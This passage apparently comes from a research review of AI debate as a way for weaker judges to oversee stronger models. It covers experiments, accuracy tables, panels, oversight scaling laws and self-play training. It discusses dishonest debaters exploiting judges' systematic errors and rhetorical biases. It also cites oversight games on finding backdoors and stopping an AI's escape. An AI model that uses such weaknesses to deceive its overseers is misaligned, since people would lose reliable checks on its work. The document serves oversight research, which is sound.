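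This choice brings back a problem from the 2018 image experiment, where the liar did much better when it didn't have to commit to a particular digit. A critic who only objects also commits to very little. The debate rules can require the critic to give something specific that the judge can test, such as an input on which the program fails or a counterexample to the proposed rule. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for providing such evidence.

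### Turns and rounds

If debaters alternate, each can reply to what the other just said, but the last speaker has the advantage of a rebuttal that goes unanswered. Simultaneous turns remove this advantage because both debaters write each statement after seeing only the earlier rounds. Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats and found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy.

They found that judges often favour whichever answer appears in a particular position, and more so in debate than in other formats. Running every debate again with the positions swapped doubled the computation and didn't make the judge more accurate on average, so they think it is enough to randomise who goes first. That is fine for an experiment, but when debate is used to check individual answers, randomising only spreads the bias evenly over the batch, and any single verdict may still depend on the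 order.

Cutting debates from three rounds to one also had no significant effect, and neither did letting the debaters submit the most persuasive of four drafts. The first result is somewhat at odds with the theory, in which long exchanges allow a weak judge to settle hard questions. But nobody had trained these models to debate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds to attack the opponent's earlier arguments. One round seems a sensible default for untrained debaters.

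### What the judge can see

The early experiments hid the source material from the judge. They mostly used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou later used for training. The debaters read the passage, but the judge saw only the extracts they quoted, so the debaters knew more than the judge even if both were equally good at reasoning. In the versions with language models, a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine.

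In the first attempts, in 2022, people debated for one or two turns, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, found that judges were more accurate after a debate between skilled humans than after hearing a single consultant. Debate did not have this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models did help judges on the same kind of question, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

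Kenton and colleagues then tested whether this held beyond tasks with hidden passages. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets, including mathematics, logic and science questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. When a passage was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge.

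On the text questions where nothing was hidden, the comparison with the unaided judge came out as follows:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues set aside the first judge as too weak to follow a debate and the last as no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate has a small benefit or none. One result at p = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence.

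The gains were probably smaller because debate had been helping in two ways, by giving the judge information and by improving the judge's reasoning. A judge who hasn't read the passage is close to guessing, so almost any genuine quotation helps. All of the judges, even the weak ones, did best when they read the article. Once the judge has all the information, debate can only help by improving its reasoning, which is what matters for supervising a more capable system. Kenton and colleagues suspect, though, that their judges underperformed because developers tune models to answer questions more than to judge between two advocates.

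In practice, there is little reason to hide material from the judge if the judge can read all of it. If it is too long, verified quotations are a reasonable substitute. Pictures are harder, because a debater's description can't be checked word for word against the original. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used a judge who could not see the image, and warns that an eloquent model can lead such a judge to a false conclusion by making up a description.

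### What to compare debate with

Whether debate appears to work depends heavily on what it is compared with. Consultancy is a realistic comparison in some respects. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a judge hearing a consultant. But consultancy is unrealistic in that the consultant is assigned an answer, which is usually wrong half the time.

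Suppose a judge goes along with the consultant 90% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the consultant is wrong in half of the sessions, the judge is 50% accurate. In open consultancy, if the consultant picks the right answer to defend 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 10%, or about 77%, even though the judge is just as gullible. A debate experiment with 70% accuracy would therefore beat the first baseline but not the second.

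Open consultancy is the fairer comparison, but overall accuracy then rewards a judge for deferring to a model that is usually right. It helps to count missed faults, where the judge accepts a faulty answer, separately from false alarms, where the judge rejects a sound one. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues found open consultancy more accurate overall than open debate. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate. They also raised somewhat more false alarms.

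The simplest alternative to debate is a judge working without advocates. Kenton and colleagues had the judge answer the question directly, but for checking finished work it makes more sense to show the judge the proposed answer and ask whether it is correct. If debate can't beat that, it isn't worth the extra compute. Carro and colleagues also insist on recording what the judge believes before the debate, because the judge model may have seen the question during training, in which case a correct verdict isn't evidence that the debate helped.

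Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that experiments built around debate don't generalise to other oversight methods. They propose comparing methods by the agent score difference, which is roughly how much better an agent scores by telling the truth than by deceiving. In a simplified version, if honest consultants persuade the judge 90% of the time and dishonest ones 80%, the difference is 10 points. If honest debaters win 70% of their debates and dishonest ones 30%, it is 40 points. This difference is arguably more relevant to training than error counts are, because it pushes a model towards honesty, but checking a batch of answers still requires the error counts.

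### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested debate with a judge that could see everything, and compared it with the fairer baselines. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the target grid exactly. In each of five model pairs, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker one judged.

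The proposer wrote an answer, and the critic said whether it agreed and why. Both then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches, after which the judge accepted or rejected the answer. Consultancy was open, and "judge alone" means the judge saw only the problem and the answer. The table shows errors as a percentage of all answers.

| Debater / judge | Missed faults: judge alone | Missed faults: consultancy | Missed faults: debate | False alarms: judge alone | False alarms: consultancy | False alarms: debate |
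|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 11.3 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

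With the first three pairs, debate reduced missed faults by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and false alarms hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, but after a debate it misjudged 8.3% of the answers. Debate had no significant overall benefit with the last two pairs.

The Opus pair looks less impressive when compared with the judge alone. Opus 4.5 missed slightly fewer faults by itself than it did after a debate. By itself it also rejected many correct grids, and debate nearly eliminated those false alarms. Debate would not have helped someone who mainly wants to stop faulty answers from getting through.

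Rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of the problems, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening. With the weakest pair, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from reject to accept and only 28 the other way, without improving the judge overall. Giving the judge more to read doesn't explain the gains either. On code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair and made the results worse with the smaller one.

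Debate's headline gains over consultancy were 14.0 points of macro-F1 for the Gemini and larger Qwen pairs and 15.7 for the Opus pair. Macro-F1 gives sound and faulty answers equal weight, however many there are of each. It is the average of one score for each group, and that score is the harmonic mean of the share of the group's answers that the judge identified and the share of the judge's verdicts for that group that were right. If 60.8% of answers are correct and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.378. The gains in accuracy were 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for Qwen.

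In a comment on the post, Michael worried that macro-F1 might favour debate only because consultancy makes judges accept more often. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated how judges would have scored with the larger Qwen pair if they had guessed at random but accepted as often as the real judges. These random judges' scores under debate and consultancy would have differed by about one point, so the metric's bias explains little of the gain.

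The baseline's quality matters more. Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pair with a simpler prompt, and with the 122-billion-parameter model as judge instead of the 35-billion one:

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, judge alone | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
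| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

With the simpler prompt, debate's score barely moves, but its lead shrinks because the judge's score without debate rises. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example independently, and the smaller judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one debate it overruled both debaters, claiming that a line of code would corrupt a list, although the line just above prevented that. About half of this pair's headline gain therefore came from the original prompt lowering the baseline score. With the gpt-oss judge, however, the simpler prompt lowered scores in every format, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts the software couldn't read.

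The post adds competition mathematics and counts debate as a success in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The gpt-oss pair, which had failed on code, is now among the successes, with a macro-F1 of 0.746 for debate and 0.682 for consultancy. But the judge alone scored 0.750, so consultancy had made the judge worse and debate roughly restored its original score. Of the three pairs tested on mathematics, only the larger Qwen pair did better with a full debate than with no advocates.

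### Why two of the pairs failed

All five stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this alone doesn't predict whether debate will work. Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs where debate worked, unlike the others, the critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts were more accurate than those of the judge alone, and the judge tested the critic's claims.

To measure the second of these, they had Claude Opus review transcripts of correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code or rederiving the rule. The successful judges had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% of cases when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw the critic's opening. Qwen3-4B's share fell from 61% to 25%.

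One tree-building problem shows how the judge checked a program with and without a debate. The program had to construct a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or report that none exists. Without a debate, the judge went through the sample inputs, found that the program handled them correctly, and accepted it. In the debate, the critic objected that the program's test for impossible totals was too lenient. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of three and worked out that the smallest possible total is five. The program would have answered "yes", so the judge rejected it.

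In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic also found a real bug. The program should have printed 1 for an input of 0, but it printed something else. The judge made a table of test cases and wrote in the row for 0 that the program handles this case separately and prints 1. The program has no such special case, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on five pairs of models, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs. It is therefore unclear which condition matters more, or whether both just reflect that the successful pairs were the most capable. No person has checked Opus's reviews. Elasky and colleagues call their diagnosis a hypothesis, and it seems most useful as a reason to test a particular pair of models before relying on that pair.

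### An audit before use

Such a test needs a sample of the answers the system will have to check, reliably labeled as correct or incorrect. For each answer, the tester records three verdicts: the judge's when it sees only the answer, the critic's, and the judge's after it has read the critic's opening. It is worth trying a few prompts for the judge alone first, because a poor prompt makes the critic look more useful than it is.

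Here is what the audit would have shown for two of the pairs on 1,000 programming answers, using the error rates that Elasky and colleagues measured with the original prompt:

| | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | gpt-oss-120B / 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 170 missed faults, 47 false alarms | 130 missed faults, 37 false alarms |
| Critic | 72 missed faults, 35 false alarms | 173 missed faults, 30 false alarms |
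| Judge after the critic's opening | 79 missed faults, 34 false alarms | 149 missed faults, 32 false alarms |
| Correct verdicts with independent checking, before and after adding the critic | 94% and 97% | 67% and 16% |

About 264 of the Qwen proposer's 1,000 answers were faulty. The judge accepted 170 of them alone and 79 with the critic's help, so this pair of critic and judge passes. The gpt-oss critic makes more errors than its judge, and the judge stops checking when it sees the critique. This pair fails both tests, and it would be better to leave the critic out or find a stronger one. If the only problem is that the judge stops checking, a different judge or prompt may be enough.

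A few hundred labelled answers are enough to detect a large difference. With 200 answers, the Qwen critic's lead of 11 percentage points in total error would be about three times its standard error, assuming the two error rates are independent. Confirming a lead of two points would take more than 3,000 labelled answers.

Incorrect labels can distort the audit. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks, debate seemed to raise the judge's acceptance rate for faulty answers from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark and, with help from language models, found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, and both debaters wrote programs that returned ten. The judge accepted them, but the benchmark's test expected nine, so the verdict counted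 as an error.

In the Qwen column, the critic made 107 errors by itself, and the judge made 113 after reading the critic's opening, so one could have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdicts. In all three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own. Michael raised a related objection, writing that a critic who is free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader" and that scalable oversight needs tests in which the debaters really are adversaries.

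A judge is useful if it can tell when the critic is wrong, and the evidence on this is not encouraging. Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems and two models from the same family are likely to make the same mistakes. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judge was probably accepting the critic's claims without checking them much of the time, even though, according to the transcript reviews, it checked nearly everything.

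Assigning sides also helps measure how often a misleading critic persuades the judge. Researchers can take answers already known to be sound or faulty, instruct the critic to endorse the faulty ones and attack the sound ones, and count how often the judge agrees with the critic. This rate is needed if the critic might ever have a reason to mislead, and it can't be inferred from an honest critic's average accuracy.

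## Choosing the judge

A model has to judge most of the debates in a large batch, and early evidence suggested that this reduces accuracy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that people judged better than language models in every format. The human judges still chose the wrong answer after 12% of debates, which Khan and colleagues attribute mostly to honest debaters who picked poor quotations. Models have improved a lot since then, and the results of the most detailed recent comparison are more complicated.

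### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Their debates cover ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing, with ten narrower subjects under each. For every subject, they wrote a true statement and a false one and assigned one to each of two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which debated for three rounds with at most 100 words per turn.

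Before reading a debate, each person chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. Carro and colleagues call those who chose correctly "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Each person then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. They gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate about the two specific statements, and chose again.

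Among the 92 people in the main version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Consultancy changed accuracy little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did.

The headline gain is probably somewhat too large, because these 92 people happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups, who read debates before discussing them, started at about 50%. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people switching to the true statement and 25 switching away from it. The effect looks real, but these judges were still wrong 41% of the time, which makes them a poor final check.

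Most of the models already knew the facts, so Carro and colleagues tested the judges both as they were and with a system prompt that gave half of them the true general belief and half the false one. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate, with an asterisk for significant changes.

| Judge | No belief assigned | Belief assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
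| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three small open models, tested without an assigned belief, all did worse after the debate, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

Debate sometimes strengthened a judge's false belief. Among judges with the false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges may have kept the false belief partly because the prompt told them to answer authentically from their assigned perspective, although it also told them to revise that perspective if the debate gave them strong reasons.

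According to the paper's title, people correct their judgements through debate and weaker models do not. That describes how judgements change during the debate, but final accuracy also matters when choosing a judge. Without an assigned belief, the five larger models ended at 79% to 96% accuracy, far above the human judges. This accuracy came mostly from what the models already knew, so it is weak evidence of how well they would judge questions beyond their knowledge, which matter most for scalable oversight. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to overturn a belief.

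The design has other limits. The debaters argued for assigned sides, and nobody had trained them to win, so the judges never faced an opponent that had learned their weaknesses. The questions covered only ten topics and needed specialised knowledge but little multi-step reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them. One of the "true" statements is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

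### Panels, votes and discussion

Carro and colleagues also asked whether several judges do better than one. After collecting individual answers, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and took each group's majority vote. The members of a group never met. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

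Discussing a debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The researchers assigned beliefs to the model panels so that a narrow majority held the true belief in half of the panels and the false belief in the other half. A vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 53.8% of the time, and a vote among seven was right 56.3% of the time. We can learn little about voting in general from these figures, because the wrong side started with the majority in half of the panels.

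The discussions between models are more informative. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, minority judges were more likely to abandon a correct answer (16.5% of the time) than a wrong one (8.6%).

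Panels of different models reversed this pattern. Their minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members also had personas of different ages and backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the models or the personas caused the reversal. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels. For now, it seems best to collect verdicts separately and to avoid discussion among copies of the same model.

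### How far the judge can lag behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game and use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its adversary rating H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

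A model has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Each model gets one rating as overseer and another as adversary, calculated from its results against all the other models. Engels and colleagues compare these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expect a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, then rise with general ability, and level off when it plays as well as possible.

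In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the correct answer. Thirteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to an early-2025 version of GPT-4o, served as both judges and debaters on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of the datasets, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The flat rating makes sense when the same model argues both sides, because a model that is better at defending a wrong answer also faces an opponent that is better at exposing its errors. If this continued to hold for stronger systems, the judge's ability would matter more than the gap in ability between the judge and the debaters.

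The paper's best-known figures concern nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, until the chain reaches the strongest system. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Assuming the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates for a total gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
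| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players must identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate leads the other games mostly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens, and the one for debate levels off at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The models in the experiment were at most 274 points apart, so the 51.7% accuracy for a judge 400 points behind its debaters is an estimate made by extending the fitted lines.

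These results don't give a maximum gap, but a judge probably needs some minimum ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes to Irving and Amanda Askell the idea that debate only helps judges above a threshold of ability. The fall in Gemma-3-4B's accuracy and the failure of the weakest judge in the 2024 tests on nine datasets both fit this idea. Above the threshold, a longer debate may make up for some of the judge's weakness, as Kenton and colleagues found when they trained debaters with a deliberately weakened judge.

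### Random and systematic errors

The example of Alice's 10,000 expense claims shows why systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the judge misreads one receipt in ten, at random. A majority vote over three independent readings would reduce the error rate to about 3%.

Now suppose the judge reads every receipt correctly but wrongly believes that the rules allow client dinners, which make up 1% of the claims. This judge makes only a tenth as many errors, but rereading a receipt won't change the ruling. Alice can inflate the total by allowing the dinners, and if Bob challenges one, the judge sides with her. If Alice disallows the dinners, a dishonest Bob can challenge her decision and win. The truthful debater loses in either role, so self-play would teach both debaters to misstate the rule.

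A judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. The summary adds that a judge has to be reliable in the worst case among all the claims debaters can steer towards, not just on average. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) had already warned that debaters might find a "bug" in a human judge.

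*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests changing the debate rules to let Bob overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions, which he has to select in advance. In theory, Alice can then win only if her argument would still hold up despite that many errors in the judge's answers.

It is difficult to decide which set of questions the share should be measured over. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters could steer their debates so that most disputed questions fall within that 1%. A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem, that the questions relevant to any one debate may be such a small fraction of all questions that Bob could overwrite every answer Alice needs, even if her argument is sound.

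Human judges have systematic weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used one of four types of rhetorical trick, including fallacies, needless jargon and extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong, but no single type had a significant effect on its own. The study included only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

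Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap could come from the speaking order or from the stories themselves, because there were only four stories and each was always debated in the same order. The two stories in which the accusing side spoke second may have been harder than the other two.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries of diverse judges as a remedy. A dishonest debater would then need a claim that most jurors get wrong in the same way. In the expense example, two jurors who understood the rule on dinners could outvote one who didn't.

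A jury only helps if its members make different errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. Its best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Carro and colleagues' panels didn't face debaters who were trying to exploit them, so it is unclear how well a jury would withstand judge hacking.

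### Letting the judge check a few facts

Another apparent remedy is to let the judge verify some of the debaters' claims. In April 2026, a researcher tested this with 106 questions about three invented continents, each with a page-long description of its politics and history. Because the continents were fictional, the judge could not know the answers from training. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. The judge could not read the description, but could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a claim. That copy was told to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

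The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, out of 318 debates in each case.

| Questions allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse when they could check a few facts. With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but that is too few debates to show an improvement over its 1.9% error rate with no questions.

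The researcher then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker called the statement false. For example, one judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not a dispute, and the checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, the judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of that debater's argument.

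A better checker would prevent many of the first kind of mistake. The second kind happens when the judge chooses a poor question, so it could occur even with a perfectly reliable tool, such as one that runs a program on a chosen input. The larger judge made this mistake less often, so it may become rarer as judges improve. A judge that works well without tools therefore needs to be tested again once it has them, with the same limit on questions as in actual use. The experiment doesn't show that verification is harmful in general, since it used one family of fairly weak models.

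### Testing a judge on known answers

The labelled answers from the audit of a debater and judge can also be used to test the judge more closely. Agreement among judges can't replace these answers. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used an AI jury to assess 60 debates, and the jurors were unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions. Without known answers, there was no way to tell which jurors were right, and even unanimous jurors could have shared an error.

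The judge should be right more often than if it accepted every answer, which is hard when the proposer is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model was right 75% of the time on its own, while people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read short arguments for both answers reached 73%, still no better than trusting the model. In a later experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

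Missed faults are usually more common than false alarms. They made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models, task and format that Elasky and colleagues reviewed. Someone who wants to keep faulty answers out should therefore set a limit on missed faults and, among the judges that meet it, choose the one with the fewest false alarms.

Repeating the debates helps separate random errors from systematic ones. For example, a tester could run five debates on each of 200 faulty answers. If the judge misses 10% of the faults at random, it should accept only one or two of the answers in three or more of their five debates. If the errors are entirely systematic, it will accept the same 20 answers every time. Reading those 20 closely may show what they have in common, such as a type of bug or a rule that the judge misunderstands.

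The tester should also look for weaknesses the way a dishonest debater would. The tester can rewrite the losing side's speeches to be longer or more technical without adding evidence, as Liu and colleagues did, and count how many verdicts change. The tester can also have a model write many arguments for the wrong verdict and check whether the judge accepts any of them, since a judge that is right about 95% of ordinary arguments may still accept the best of 100 bad ones.

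Training the debaters will change which questions reach the judge. UK AISI points out that testers can read these questions directly from the debates, so after each round of training they can take a fresh sample, have experts work out the correct answers and test the judge again.

People can use the same sample to check whether the judge is more accurate when it is more confident. Among the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 61% to 75% when the researchers kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, but that left just 28% of the verdicts. If a model's confidence is similarly useful, people could review the cases where it is unsure. They would still need to check some confident verdicts, since a judge may be just as confident in its systematic errors.

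## Training debaters by self-play

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do much worse once the debaters are trained on its verdicts. Over thousands of debates, they learn what the judge accepts, which can help them give better answers or persuade it to accept bad ones. Researchers have only recently trained capable models this way. So far, the proposers have mostly learned to give better answers, while the critics have learned some undesirable behaviors.

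### One training step

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the procedure in most detail, in their 2026 paper on debate training. A single model plays both sides. Its prompt tells it whether it is Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, or Bob, who criticises her solution. One debate goes like this:

1. As Alice, the model reasons in private and then writes a solution that Bob and the judge can read.
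2. As Bob, the same model reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge, a weaker model, reads all of this and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does so eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes that she wins. Bob's reward is 1 − r.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that turns with high rewards become more likely. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never changes.

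If Alice gets six of the eight votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The correct answer is not used to calculate either reward.

To use a reward of 0.75, the training algorithm has to compare it with the rewards for other attempts at the same turn. Kenton and colleagues therefore choose one of the two turns at random for each problem and have the model write it several times. If they choose Alice's turn, the model writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique and eight votes. If they choose Bob's, the model writes one solution and several critiques of it. Only the repeated turn is used for training, so about half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob.

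Google DeepMind's learning algorithm is proprietary, but a common approach is to subtract the average reward of the group. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem:

| Solution | Votes for Alice | Alice's reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | +0.375 |
| C | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | −0.125 |
| D | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.375 |

Solution A's score of 0.75 is above the average of 0.625, so training makes Alice slightly more likely to produce it. If the other three solutions had all won 8–0, the same 6–2 vote would have been below average, and training would have made solution A less likely. Bob's critiques are also compared with each other. A critique that leaves Alice with six votes earns him 0.25, and training makes it less likely if his other critiques of that solution did better.

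If the judge gives all eight votes to the same side whatever the model writes, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Using eight votes reduces the judge's random errors but not its systematic ones.

After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first turn. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about the work that Bob's job is to make the reward accurate, so they mostly don't mind how he argues as long as Alice's solutions get better.

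### Earlier attempts

In 2023, Anthropic tried a simpler version, which Ansh Radhakrishnan describes in a progress update. The researchers trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers to questions about a passage that the judge could not read. The debaters never saw each other's arguments. The researchers also trained the judge on questions with known answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that got the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had probably become better at reading arguments. The hope in training debaters is that stronger debaters will lead to more accurate verdicts, but they did not clearly do so here.

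Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did find this effect on the same kind of question. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate, using a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained against the same judge also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

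Rebuttal contributed little to the gain. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it read two one-sided cases side by side, written by consultants who had not seen the opposing case. The debaters had mainly learned to use more evidence. After training they quoted almost twice as much of the passage, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

In both experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so they could measure whether the judge's verdicts improved but not whether the model's own answers did.

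### Debate against a single player

Kenton and colleagues let Alice choose her own answer. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model started slightly below this level and soon overtook it, much as a new model would if its developer trained it using the previous generation.

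The experiment compared debate with two other kinds of training. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads Alice's solution without a critique. The other, which served as an approximate upper bound on performance, rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer, without using a judge.

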